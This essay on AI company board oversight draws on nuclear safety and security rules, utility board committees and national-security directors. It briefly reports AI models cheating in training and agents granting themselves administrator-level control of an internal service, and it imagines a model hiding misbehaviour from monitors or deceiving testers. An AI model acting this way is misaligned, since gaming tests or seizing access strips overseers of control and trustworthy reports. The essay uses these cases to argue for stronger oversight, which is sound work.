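A federal rule, 10 CFR 73.58, addresses conflicts between safety and security at every operating nuclear power reactor (Code of Federal Regulations, *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors*, 2009). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2009) issued it when it revised its security rules after the September 11 attacks.

Before a company changes a plant's configuration, conditions or security, it must assess and manage any harm the change could do to safety or security, including to the site's emergency plan. The rule covers "planned and emergent activities", so it applies to urgent repairs as well as long-planned projects. Its examples include maintenance, new procedures, changes to the duties of operators or guards, and new limits on access. If the company finds a potential conflict, it must tell the appropriate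 staff and prevent or offset the harm so that the plant still meets its safety and security requirements.

Suppose a plant wants to put a steel gate across a corridor to slow down intruders. Operators use the corridor to reach an emergency pump, which they must start within 10 minutes of a failure. The walk takes 6 minutes, and opening the gate would add 5, so they would arrive a minute too late. The company would have to tell the operators and the guards about the problem and deal with it before installing the gate. It could move the gate, let operators open it quickly with a badge, or station someone near the pump.

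The rule works in the other direction too. If maintenance workers need to remove part of a wall to replace a pipe, the company has to consider whether an intruder could get through the hole. It might post a guard there until the workers have rebuilt the wall.

The rule ranks neither safety nor security above the other. It can do this because the NRC sets minimum requirements for both, and a company can't resolve a conflict by falling below either minimum. An AI company writes many of its own standards, so its managers could remove a conflict by lowering one of them. A board committee that reviewed conflicts would therefore also need to see any change to the standards.

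The rule also doesn't mention the board of directors. Engineers and security staff can settle a question about a gate without involving a director, which is sensible because a part-time committee would add little. But directors can use the assessments for oversight. A committee can ask how many changes the staff assessed last quarter, how many conflicts they found, and why nobody found one in a project that later went wrong. The answers would be useful whether the board has one committee for safety and security or two separate ones.

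### The proposal to shorten the rule

In March 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) extended the rule to reactors licensed under new regulations for advanced designs. Three months later, it proposed removing the rule and putting a shorter requirement elsewhere in its regulations. The NRC says companies would still have to evaluate and manage changes so as to prevent or reduce harm to safety or security. It considers the rest of the current text too detailed for a regulation and better suited to guidance.

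The change is a small part of a large package. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to cut unnecessary burdens in its reactor security rules and respond to "credible risks". The package would also drop the fixed minimum of ten armed responders at a plant and cut tactical drills from four a year to two. The NRC estimates the package would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings. Public comments closed in July. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, because *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (Hale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the order.

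Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026) describes the package as a move from prescriptive requirements to a "performance-based framework". A prescriptive rule lists what a company must do, while a performance-based rule states the result and lets the company choose the method. The case for performance-based rules is fairly strong in nuclear power because reactor designs now differ a lot, and a list written for old plants may require pointless work at new ones.

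It is weaker for AI companies because a performance-based rule depends on being able to tell whether the company has achieved the result. A plant can time how long its operators take to reach the pump, but nobody can measure as directly whether a new limit on access has made a dangerous model harder to notice. A list of changes that always require a review would be cruder, but staff could follow it and directors could check that they had.

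### Openness and secrecy in the IAEA's guidance

The 2009 rule deals mainly with changes at a single plant. In 2010, the IAEA published a broader report by its expert advisory panel, the International Nuclear Safety Group. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as INSAG-24, discusses ways to achieve safety and security together, including both administrative and technical arrangements.

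One of its concerns is that the two fields encourage different habits. Safety improves when workers report mistakes and plants share what they have learned, but security requires people to keep weaknesses confidential. If a plant discovers that its backup generators fail when a certain room floods, other plants with the same design need to know, but the same information would help a saboteur. Both habits are reasonable, but a manager trained in only one field may see the other as carelessness or obstruction. AI companies face the same conflict when they decide what evaluators may see and publish.

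The plant could warn other operators about the generators through a restricted channel and publish a general lesson about flooding. This works well when the people who need a warning are easy to identify. It works less well in AI safety research, where the most useful critic might be someone the company doesn't know.

Later guidance follows the same principle. In the IAEA's *New Publication*, Lydie Evrard, a senior official, says that safety measures must not weaken security, and security measures must not weaken safety. The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024) collects the agency's requirements and advice for regulators and describes regulators' practices. The IAEA allows more than one regulator. According to its slides, a country must designate an "authority or authorities" for the two fields.

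The IAEA has one expert group for safety and another for security, and the chairs of both signed the foreword to a joint report on the two fields, IAEA (2023). World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security* had reported earlier that the agency was starting a technical series to cover both fields, which it had previously treated in separate reports. Two committees at an AI company could also stay separate and write joint rules on subjects such as evaluators' access. But the experts' joint report came 13 years after INSAG-24, and a company that releases several models a year would need its committees to agree in weeks.

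### Where do three utilities put safety and security?

American companies that run reactors all have to follow the interface rule, but they divide the work among their directors in different ways.

Southern Company, which owns electric and gas utilities in the American South, has separate board committees for security and safety, according to its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). The Business Security and Resiliency Committee oversees cybersecurity, physical security, the company's use of AI and its ability to keep operating through a disruption. The Operations, Environmental and Safety Committee oversees safety, nuclear plants, other power plants, electric lines, gas, large construction projects and environmental policy. Each committee met five times in 2025.

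Two directors, Dale Klein and Kristine Svinicki, sat on both the four-member security committee and the other committee, which had five members. Both are former chairs of the NRC and were serving on it when it issued the interface rule in 2009. That experience made them unusually well prepared to notice when a new security measure might interfere with running a reactor.

However, Klein was due to retire from the board at the May 2026 annual meeting. Svinicki would then be the only link between the committees unless the board appointed another shared member. She has been on both committees since she joined the board in 2021, according to Nuclear News' *Former NRC chairman joins Southern Company board* (2021). She also serves on three committees at another energy company. Serving on both committees lets a member carry information between them, but it takes up more of her time.

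Southern Company has other ways to keep its committees from overlooking a subject. The full board checks at least once a year that each major risk is assigned to a suitable committee or to the board itself. The audit committee receives a report of which risk reviews have taken place and who did them. These checks take little effort, and HII, whose proxy statement names no committee for product safety, could adopt similar ones. They can confirm that a review happened, but not whether the directors asked good questions.

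Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, has a Safety and Nuclear Oversight Committee that covers wildfires, worker and public safety, nuclear and other power plants, gas and electric operations, emergency response and cybersecurity, according to PG&E's *2026 Joint Proxy Statement* (2026). The parent company and the utility each have such a committee, and the two meet together. They are responsible for most of the major risks on the company's list and met seven times in 2025, more often than any other committee except audit.

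The main danger on this committee may be that safety crowds out security, the reverse of what critics fear at an AI company. PG&E's equipment started the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, and wildfire has dominated the company's dealings with regulators since then. The proxy statement's account of the committee's work in 2025 begins with the wildfire plan, then covers worker and public safety, safety culture and nuclear operations. It never mentions cybersecurity by name, though it refers to risks to "technologies". The summary is short, so the committee may still have spent many hours on cybersecurity. But the summary's emphasis fits the pattern at the Coast Guard, where attention followed the latest disaster.

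Under an agreement with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's utility regulator, every member of PG&E's committee must have substantial expertise in at least one of three areas. These are wildfire safety, the safe operation of a gas company, and a third area that a director can satisfy with experience in either nuclear safety or enterprise risk management, including cybersecurity. As the company describes the requirement, a committee made up entirely of wildfire experts would meet it. An AI company that copied the idea should require the committee as a whole to include at least one expert in alignment and one in security.

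Constellation, which runs more reactors than any other American company, has a separate board committee for nuclear oversight. Quartr's *Constellation Energy (CEG) Proxy filing summary* lists the other three committees as audit and risk, compensation, and corporate governance. In Constellation's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the directors say the company has completed its purchase of Calpine, which brought it the country's largest set of gas-fired power plants. A dedicated committee should help keep attention on the reactors while the rest of the board works on absorbing a large gas business. It isn't clear from the committees' names who oversees security. The audit and risk committee might well handle cybersecurity, as it does at many large companies, while the nuclear committee handles the guards and barriers at reactors. That would split cyber and physical security between two committees,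 although an attacker could combine hacking with a physical break-in.

| Company | Cybersecurity | Physical security | Reactor safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Company | Business Security and Resiliency | Business Security and Resiliency | Operations, Environmental and Safety |
| PG&E | Safety and Nuclear Oversight | Not named, but possibly included in risks to facilities | Safety and Nuclear Oversight |
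| Constellation | Unclear from the committees' names | Unclear from the committees' names | Nuclear Oversight |

A separate committee may give a subject less extra time than the committee's name suggests. Suppose every meeting lasts three hours and directors divide the time evenly among their subjects. PG&E's committee would have 21 hours a year for seven or eight subjects, and Southern's security committee would have 15 hours for four or five. Cybersecurity would get roughly three hours a year at either company. Southern's security committee leaves nuclear safety to others, but it has taken on AI and resilience.

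### Is there any evidence on results?

No study appears to compare utilities that have a joint committee for safety and security with those that have separate ones. Such a study would be difficult to do well because few companies run reactors, serious accidents and attacks are rare, and the companies differ in ways that matter far more than their committees. PG&E, for example, has a worse record on wildfires than most utilities partly because it runs power lines through dry forests. Its regulator also helped shape its committee, so the committee is partly a result of past failures.

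The best-documented oversight failure at an American reactor in recent decades involved corrosion, not attackers. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the high-pressure water. Warning signs had appeared for years, including rust-colored deposits on the lid and air filters that kept clogging with rust.

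Official reviews blamed both the company and its regulator. NRC staff had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that they agreed largely to limit the company's costs. A 2004 GAO review found that the NRC's inspections had given the agency inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant. After its own investigation, the company admitted that managers had put production first and done the minimum that regulations required.

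Moving security to another committee would have done little for Davis-Besse, because the company had put production and cost ahead of the warnings. The interface rule, which the NRC adopted seven years later, would probably not have helped either. It applies when a company changes something, and the lid corroded gradually during normal operation.

AI companies have a similar problem. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run before the Hugging Face attack, although nobody had chosen to make the models cheat. A review that starts only when staff propose a change would miss such a trend. The company also needs people who lose nothing from a delayed release to regularly inspect models that it believes are working normally.

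### What would trigger a review at an AI company?

The interface rule requires a company to check for conflicts between safety and security at each change, however its board has arranged its committees. An AI company that borrowed the idea would have to decide which changes to review. A nuclear plant has a fixed design and detailed records of every modification, but engineers at an AI company change code all day. Reviewing every edit would either stop their work or become a formality.

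A workable rule might be to review any change that affects what a model can reach or what its overseers can see. Most edits affect neither. Lowering a model's safeguards for a hacking test or connecting its test environment to a new network affects what it can reach. Putting a project in a secret compartment, deleting logs, or narrowing an evaluator's access affects what overseers can see. Some personnel decisions would also need review. When OpenAI dismissed Korbak, it removed METR's technical point of contact, and a review beforehand could have settled who would answer METR's questions next.

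The July repairs at OpenAI show why safety and security assessments should cover urgent work. After agents took control of an internal service, staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests two days later. A nuclear operator would have had to treat a comparable repair as an emergent activity and assess it for both safety and security. The same requirement at OpenAI would have given alignment staff a reason to be involved before the restart and to ask whether the agents would try again.

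The nuclear rule also works only if a company knows when it is changing its plant. OpenAI's agents gave themselves administrator-level control, a major change to the configuration of its systems that no employee had proposed. An AI company would therefore need monitoring good enough to detect when a model had expanded its own access, and would have to start a review whenever it detected this.

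## Do directors from national security change how a company handles risk?

The former nuclear regulators on Southern Company's board understood both safety and security. AI companies have instead recruited generals, intelligence chiefs and defense officials, most of whom know far more about spies and hackers than about how AI models behave. Appointing them could therefore improve a company's security without improving its oversight of alignment. But it could also bring in people who are good at imagining how a safeguard might fail.

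### Four appointments

| Person | Earlier post | Role | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Head of the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command | Director at OpenAI and member of the SSC since June 2024 | Still on both in August |
| Richard Fontaine | Official at the National Security Council and the State Department | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust since 2025 | Still a trustee in October |
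| Keith Alexander | Head of the NSA and US Cyber Command | Director at Amazon from 2020 | Did not seek re-election in May |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | Adviser to OpenAI, not a director | Appointed in November |

Nakasone's appointment is the most important of the four for alignment, because he sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a model's release. He previously led the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, and Cyber Command, which carries out military operations on computer networks. OpenAI (2024) said he would join the SSC as a "first priority". It wanted him to help protect its supercomputers, model weights and customer data, and to help it learn how AI could defend hospitals, schools and banks against hackers.

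Those are all security tasks. Yet Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) described the appointment as part of an effort to convince skeptics that OpenAI was doing enough to make its models safe. If that was the aim, Nakasone was an odd choice. OpenAI had recently disbanded its superalignment team after several of its leaders quit, and that team's work had little to do with keeping out hackers.

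Fortune (2025) listed Nakasone as one of the committee's four members in November 2025, and Inside Philanthropy still listed him in August 2026. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that under the 2025 restructuring he was also to serve on the commercial company's board, which made him responsible for both the company's safety and its business, including sales to the government.

Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and spent four years on a board that advises the Pentagon. Anthropic gave different reasons for choosing him and hardly mentioned computer security. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, said Fontaine would help guide the company through AI's effects on global security. Dario Amodei tied the appointment to his belief that democracies must keep their lead in responsible AI development.

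Fontaine's influence on security and alignment is indirect, because the trustees mainly choose directors and give advice. Anthropic also intends the Trust to have expertise in national security, according to its registration statement. Kahn reports that another trustee, Chris Stubbs, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defense and technology. He and Fontaine made up half of the four trustees in October, and both had advised the government on defense.

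Alexander ran the NSA when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about its mass surveillance in 2013. Amazon reported in its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) that he told the company on April 7 he would not stand for re-election. GeekWire reported that Amazon gave no reason. Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist who co-wrote a book about AI, chairs the Security Committee. The board also kept Jamie Gorelick, a former Defense Department general counsel who served on the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. If Amazon published what the committee discussed, researchers could compare its discussions before and after Alexander's departure.

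Driscoll's job is the least like oversight. OpenAI created a post for him, senior counselor for national security modernization. He will advise senior leaders and allied governments on using AI for defense and cybersecurity, and help OpenAI's staff understand what national-security agencies need. His duties concern how governments adopt the technology, not whether a model is safe enough to release. He has no vote on the board, and OpenAI did not give him a role on the SSC.

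### Surveillance, secrecy and government influence

Snowden called Nakasone's appointment a "willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" and told people never to trust OpenAI or its products, according to Roytburg (2024) in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director*. His fear is understandable because people tell chatbots about their health, work and marriages, and an intelligence agency could learn a great deal from those records.

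OpenAI's stated reason for the appointment, that it needed help against increasingly sophisticated hackers, is plausible. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to want its models, and few people know more about their methods than a former head of the NSA. The appointment alone is weak evidence of a plan to spy on users. A part-time director doesn't run the computers that hold users' conversations, and American agencies don't need a director's help to get data because they can already use court orders and surveillance laws to demand it from companies.

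Managers have some choice about whether to fight a broad government request. A milder, more plausible version of Snowden's worry is that a director who spent years making such requests may see them as routine and might not ask why the company complied. OpenAI could address this by having directors without intelligence backgrounds review how it handles government demands, and by publishing as much about those demands as the law allows.

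Secrecy matters more for alignment. Intelligence officers work under need-to-know rules because a careless disclosure can get someone killed. A director with that training might treat an outside evaluator's request mainly as a leak risk. The same director might also be better than colleagues at distinguishing information that needs protection from information that is only embarrassing, having seen officials classify both. Nakasone's views on evaluators' access aren't public, so it would be unfair to assume he favors restricting it. However, Rob Joyce, one of the SSC's early advisers, had led the NSA's cybersecurity work under Nakasone, which made the two more likely to share assumptions.

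Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, criticized Nakasone's move to OpenAI as an example of the revolving door between government and business. It agreed that AI safety was extremely important but objected to OpenAI using it to "ram through" the appointment. The objection is partly about wording, because when a company describes a cybersecurity expert as a contribution to "safety and security", people who worry about alignment may think it has responded to their concerns.

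Driscoll's appointment raised the question of government influence more sharply because he joined OpenAI two months after leaving the Pentagon. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, describes his efforts there to speed up drone development and replace custom-built military software with commercial products. Such policies could help a company like OpenAI win business. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI was hiring important officials to "strengthen their relationship with the government" and its business with government agencies.

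Driscoll said he was joining to help the United States and its allies use the technology responsibly. He left the government after reported clashes with the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, over promotions and modernization, so he may have less influence at the Pentagon than his old title suggests. Federal law limits how soon former senior officials can lobby their old departments, but it generally lets them advise a company behind the scenes. Even if the arrangement is entirely proper, it may give OpenAI more reason to keep a large customer happy.

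Directors from national security could affect a company through their expertise, their government connections, or the way they think about threats. Researchers have studied all three, but mostly in executives and in other industries.

### Expertise

Directors' expertise can change what companies do, although not always for the better. *Financial Expertise of Directors* (Güner, Malmendier and Tate, 2008) followed American companies over time and found that they raised more outside money after commercial bankers joined their boards. However, the extra money went to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities. These companies were attractive borrowers for a bank, but their shareholders gained little from the loans.

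The bankers had a conflict of interest because they still worked for lenders, whereas Nakasone has retired from the NSA. Even so, the study supports the modest prediction that a board with a security expert will do more about security. It gives no reason to expect the board to pay more attention to alignment.

It is harder to show that expertise reduces harm. Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) compared American companies with and without a technology committee on the board, using security breaches reported from 2005 to 2014. Companies with a committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year. Newer committees and attacks from outside the company accounted for most of the difference. After breaches by outsiders, stock prices fell less at companies with a committee.

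The committees probably did not cause the extra breaches. Boards may have formed committees after an attack or because they expected one, and new committees may have pushed staff to look harder for intruders and so find more. The link was weaker for older committees, perhaps because directors become more useful with practice. A simpler possible explanation is that companies formed committees after a bad year and then had an ordinary one. The study looked at whether a company had a committee, not at the members' careers, so it can't show whether a general would do better than a software executive.

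Shive and Forster (2017) look more directly at former officials in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*. They found that measures of risk fell at American financial firms after the firms hired people from the agencies that regulated them. We would expect risk to rise if the new hires had mainly helped their employers get around the rules. The result is more consistent with former regulators knowing how to manage risk, although a firm that had already decided to become more careful might also hire one.

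This evidence is encouraging about former officials who know the particular danger their new employer faces. Christiano is the best match at OpenAI because the OpenAI Foundation credits him with experience at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation across two administrations. Nakasone is also a good match for the security half of the SSC's work.

#### Theranos

Theranos shows the risk of having famous directors oversee a technology they don't understand. The company claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its directors included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz; a former defense secretary, William Perry; a retired admiral, Gary Roughead; and a retired Marine general, James Mattis. Very few of the directors had medical training.

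Theranos's own device could perform only a few of the tests, and the company ran most of them on other manufacturers' machines. Shultz's grandson Tyler, who worked there, warned him that something was wrong, but Shultz believed Holmes. The Securities and Exchange Commission later alleged that Holmes had also told investors that the US military was using the device in Afghanistan, which was untrue. Several directors were unusually well placed to check that claim, if they knew she was making it. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

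More scientists on the board might have asked better questions, but Holmes controlled a majority of the votes and could have ignored them. She was also deliberately deceiving people. The SSC is in a better position than the Theranos board because it has power over releases, Kolter and Christiano can judge technical evidence, and security, Nakasone's field, is half of its job. The Theranos case is more relevant to a committee made up mostly of former officials, whose reputations might lead employees and investors to assume that someone had checked the science.

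### Connections to government

Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013) provide the best evidence about connections. They studied large American companies whose boards included former politicians and officials, and used the 1994 elections, in which the Republicans unexpectedly won both houses of Congress, to test whether those directors' party ties affected government contracts. After the election, companies with Republican connections won substantially more government business, while those with Democratic connections won less.

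The study's design is strong because the companies had chosen their directors before the election, so a sudden wish for contracts could not explain the difference. The result suggests that a director's connections can be worth money even if her knowledge and habits stay the same. However, the study measured connections to political parties, which a career officer may not have. It also didn't test whether the contracts made the companies' products more or less safe.

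A director's government contacts can help an AI company with both safety and security. Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service is trying to recruit an employee, and government scientists may know more than the company about whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon. A trusted former official on the board could get those warnings to the right people faster. But the same contacts could make it harder for the board to stop a release. If the Army were relying on a model that had begun to deceive its testers, directors who valued the relationship might accept a promise to fix the problem later.

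These benefits don't require a seat on the safety committee. An adviser such as Driscoll can make introductions, and a company can appoint someone with a security clearance to receive government warnings. Keeping that work away from the SSC would give its members one less reason to consider the customer when they judge a model. The separation would be incomplete at OpenAI as long as SSC members also sat on the commercial company's board.

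### Habits of mind

Military experience appears to make chief executives more cautious in some ways. *Military CEOs* (Benmelech and Frydman, 2015) studied the heads of large American companies from 1980 to 2006. Those who had served invested less, and their companies did better when their industries were in trouble. They were also up to 70% less likely to be involved in corporate fraud.

People who volunteer for the military may already be more cautious or honest than others, so comparing executives who served with those who did not would not show that service had changed them. Benmelech and Frydman therefore used each executive's birth year. Men born in the 1920s were much more likely to have served than men born a few decades later, mainly because of the Second World War and the Korean War. If the older men ran their companies differently, and nothing else about their generation explained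 the difference, military service probably did.

The assumption about their generation is the weak point, because men born in the 1920s also grew up during the Great Depression. Malmendier, Tate and Yan (2011) found that chief executives with Depression childhoods avoided debt, so some of the caution could have come from childhood hardship rather than military service. They also found that chief executives with military experience followed more aggressive financial policies, including more borrowing. Both studies could be right, since they measured different decisions, but together they make it hard to describe veterans as simply cautious or bold.

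The evidence on misconduct is more consistent. Koch-Bayram and Wernicke (2018), in *Drilled to Obey?*, found that companies led by military veterans were less likely to commit financial reporting fraud or to backdate stock options, which means pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower. They favor the explanation that military training teaches people to follow rules.

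A director who respects rules would be valuable on a safety committee when a company is tempted to relax its own thresholds, as Silicon Valley Bank was with its limit on interest-rate risk. Respect for rules helps less when nobody has written the right one, because the director then has to be curious enough to look beyond the required tests. Directors from a strict hierarchy may also defer to the chief executive, although former generals are used to demanding answers.

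The habit most specific to national security is asking how an opponent would get around a safeguard. This habit could also help a committee oversee AI agents, but none of the studies of military executives measured it, so its value for alignment is a reasonable guess.

The same habit can also focus a director on the wrong threat. Someone who has spent decades worrying about a rival state may think the worst outcome is for that state to build advanced AI first, and so may want the company to move faster. Amodei's comments on Fontaine's appointment show that Anthropic's leaders also give weight to that concern. Whether the concern justifies moving faster depends on how likely the rival is to catch up and how likely the company's own models are to escape control. A director trained in international politics can help estimate the first likelihood but probably not the second.

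#### Naval reactors and submarines

Some military careers are much closer to safety work than others. After the American submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program that requires documented proof that the parts keeping water out of a submarine meet their specifications. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under it. Officers who run the Navy's nuclear reactors receive similarly strict training, and they learn to report small faults before they combine into a large one.

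After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the board that investigated the accident cited the Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, and its reactor program as models for NASA. It praised the reactor program partly because its leaders wanted to hear bad news and minority opinions. A director who had worked in either program might be very good at asking an AI lab for the records behind a reassuring summary, and would be less likely than many directors to treat an employee who disagrees as a nuisance.

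The Navy knows what a sound weld or a working valve looks like, but nobody can yet certify in the same way that a model is aligned. The first chair of Boeing's safety committee was a former nuclear submarine officer, and a door plug still blew out of one of the company's planes less than five years after the committee began work. One director can't bring a whole organization's discipline to a company. Still, a former reactor officer is a better candidate for the safety half of a joint committee than someone whose career was in intelligence, if both are equally willing to learn about AI.

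### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Companies tend to appoint directors from national security in response to circumstances they already face. OpenAI chose Nakasone when it expected more serious attacks, and it hired Driscoll while it was seeking more defense work. HSBC likewise recruited former police and intelligence officials after a financial-crime scandal. If attacks and defense contracts both increased after OpenAI's appointments, the appointments might not have caused either increase.

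Better detection can also make a company's security look worse when it has improved. Suppose intruders break into a company 10 times a year and its staff notice 4 of the break-ins. A new director persuades the company to improve its defenses and monitoring, and the next year staff notice 6 of 8 break-ins. Reported breaches have risen by half, although actual break-ins have fallen by a fifth. Counts of misbehaving AI agents could mislead in the same way, because a company with poor monitoring would have fewer cases to report.

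The studies of chief executives avoid some of these problems, but they are a poor guide to directors. A chief executive makes decisions every day, while Nakasone is one member of a committee that meets part-time. Most of the veterans in the older studies had served for a few years as young men and then spent decades in business, whereas Nakasone spent his whole career in the Army. A long career might have a stronger effect than a few years of service, or a different one, since senior officers also learn to manage budgets, politicians and contractors.

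Researchers know less about directors from the military and intelligence agencies than about chief executives with military service. AI companies have appointed too few of these directors for a statistical study, and each appointment coincided with other changes. Nakasone joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee within a month of its creation, so there is no earlier period to compare with his time there. Christiano's arrival in 2026 makes any later change in the committee's work harder to attribute to Nakasone.

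No published study appears to measure whether directors from national security give more or less attention to AI alignment. Existing studies measure fraud, investment, borrowing, contracts, financial risk and reported breaches. A director could improve a company's record on all of these without examining alignment problems, such as why a model cheated on a test.

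## Which committee designs could serve both purposes?

A company can't predict from directors' careers how they will divide their attention between security and alignment, but it has more control over what its committees may decide and who reports to them. It could have one committee for both subjects, and could reserve agenda time or a subcommittee for alignment. It could instead have separate committees that share a member and meet together after incidents involving both subjects, or it could leave safety to a body outside the board.

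| Design | Who receives reports | Who can stop a release | Who decides a dispute over evaluator access | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint committee | The committee, from both the security chief and the head of alignment | The committee | The committee | The more urgent subject fills the meetings |
| Joint committee with an alignment subcommittee or reserved time | The subcommittee sees alignment reports in full, and the committee sees its conclusions along with the security reports | The committee | The committee, on the subcommittee's advice | The other directors stop following alignment |
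| Separate committees with a shared member | Each committee on its own subject, and both on incidents that involve both | The safety committee | The two committees, meeting together | Delay or deadlock |
| Safety body outside the board | The outside body on safety, and the board on security | The outside body, if it has a legal right to | The outside body if its agreement with the company says so, and otherwise management | The company tells it too little |

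The table assumes that the company has given its safety overseers power over releases. Without that power, all four designs only produce advice.

OpenAI's SSC combines two of the designs, because it is a joint committee and sits outside the commercial company. The California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI calls for a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC's chair may attend all the commercial board's meetings and receives the information that the board's directors regularly get. An outside safety body at another company could also get its power from a contract and its information from a right to attend board meetings.

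Some evidence suggests that the SSC uses its power. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested two model delays and that its requests for more data had held up other models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. He also said that nobody had pushed back. This is encouraging, but the reasons for the delays aren't public, so they may have had nothing to do with alignment. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee or that the delays caused them little trouble.

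### A suspected leak before a release

Suppose a company plans to release a model in 14 days. Four outside evaluators working in its offices need 10 more days to find out whether the model hides misbehavior from its monitors. A news site then publishes details of a secret training method. Logs show that the four evaluators and 60 employees recently opened the relevant file. The security chief wants to end the evaluators' access that day, while the head of alignment says the company needs their results before it releases the model.

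The logs alone are weak evidence against the evaluators. If all 64 people were equally likely to be the source, the chance that it was one of the four evaluators would be 1 in 16. The security chief may know more, but the directors have to ask what it is. Neither executive is neutral, since the security chief would take the blame for a second leak and the head of alignment may have chosen the evaluators. Other executives may want the release to go ahead on time. The worst outcome for safety would be ending the evaluation but keeping the release date, which could easily happen if different people made the two decisions.

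#### One joint committee

A joint committee could hear both executives in one meeting and decide about access and the release together. Its members would be accountable for both leaks and missed dangers. A second leak could embarrass them within days, while a danger that the evaluators would have found might not appear for months, and people might never connect it to the canceled tests. The directors could therefore favor security even if they cared equally about safety. They would also be less willing to doubt the security chief's case if they had recently ordered a crackdown on leaks.

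OpenAI already has a procedure that could bring such a dispute to its joint committee, the SSC. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, disagreements about access go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the SSC. If that doesn't settle them, Transluce can go to the committee directly. The SSC will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings.

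This is a real improvement on the July investigation, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant the evaluators more access, and their staff need its approval. Altman promised in September that their access would be comparable to an employee's, but Transluce says it isn't. It is unclear whether the SSC could overrule a decision to end the work. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't explained which decisions count as "safety and security" matters that need the committee's approval.

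#### A joint committee with an alignment subcommittee

A subcommittee of two directors who understood alignment could read the evaluators' interim results that evening and tell the others what 10 more days would add. They might find that the company's own staff could finish most of the tests, or that the evaluators had just seen something alarming. The full committee would then have more evidence than the head of alignment's word. However, the subcommittee might be too protective of an evaluation it had approved, and the other three members of a five-person committee could still outvote it.

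Reserved agenda time would help less in this case because the dispute would probably arise between meetings. It would still help if the directors had used it earlier to learn what the evaluation was for.

#### Separate committees

If two committees of three share one member, five people attend the joint meeting. When the two security directors vote to end access and the two safety directors vote to continue it, the shared member decides. The company should therefore fill that seat with someone who knows both fields and has time for both committees.

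Each side would probably get a fuller hearing than on a joint committee, and the disagreement would be on record. But arranging the meeting takes time. If the security chief suspended access and the committees took a week to meet, the evaluators would have seven days left for ten days of work. The delay would settle the dispute in favor of security unless the safety committee also postponed the release.

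#### A body outside the board

An outside body would have the least reason to protect the launch date, but it would also be the worst placed to judge the evidence about the leak. The security chief could say that the investigation was too sensitive to share, especially if the body had appointed the suspected evaluators and so had its own conflict of interest. The board might end the evaluators' access while the outside body blocked the release, leaving a standoff until one side gave way.

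Among the 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only Anthropic had a clear oversight body outside its board. Meta has an outside body for a different purpose, the Oversight Board, which rules on disputes about posts on Facebook and Instagram. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Oversight Board members, presents it as an example for AI companies. Meta has agreed to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its advice on policy. An AI company could similarly accept binding rulings on evaluators' access while keeping control of its general security rules. These rulings would have to come much faster than the Oversight Board's, because Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post weeks later, but an evaluation loses much of its value if it finishes after the model's release.

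#### A compromise

The directors can grant partial access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to let auditors see sensitive material safely, including different levels of access for different people, limits on how much they can see and for how long, and "clean rooms", which are controlled spaces for examining material. The leak in this case concerned a training document, so the company could close the document files to the evaluators and let them finish testing the model under supervision. Directors under any of the four designs could order this if someone told them it was possible.

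Starting external evaluation earlier would also make the dispute less urgent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise during training and internal use, as in the Hugging Face incident. Evaluators who had been embedded for months would already have given the company most of their findings by the time of the leak.

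### What could matter more than the number of committees?

Under any design, including an alignment expert among the people who decide would improve the decision. Without one, the directors have to weigh a leak they can read about in the news against a technical warning they can't assess. An expert could assess the warning, and might conclude that the head of alignment was exaggerating.

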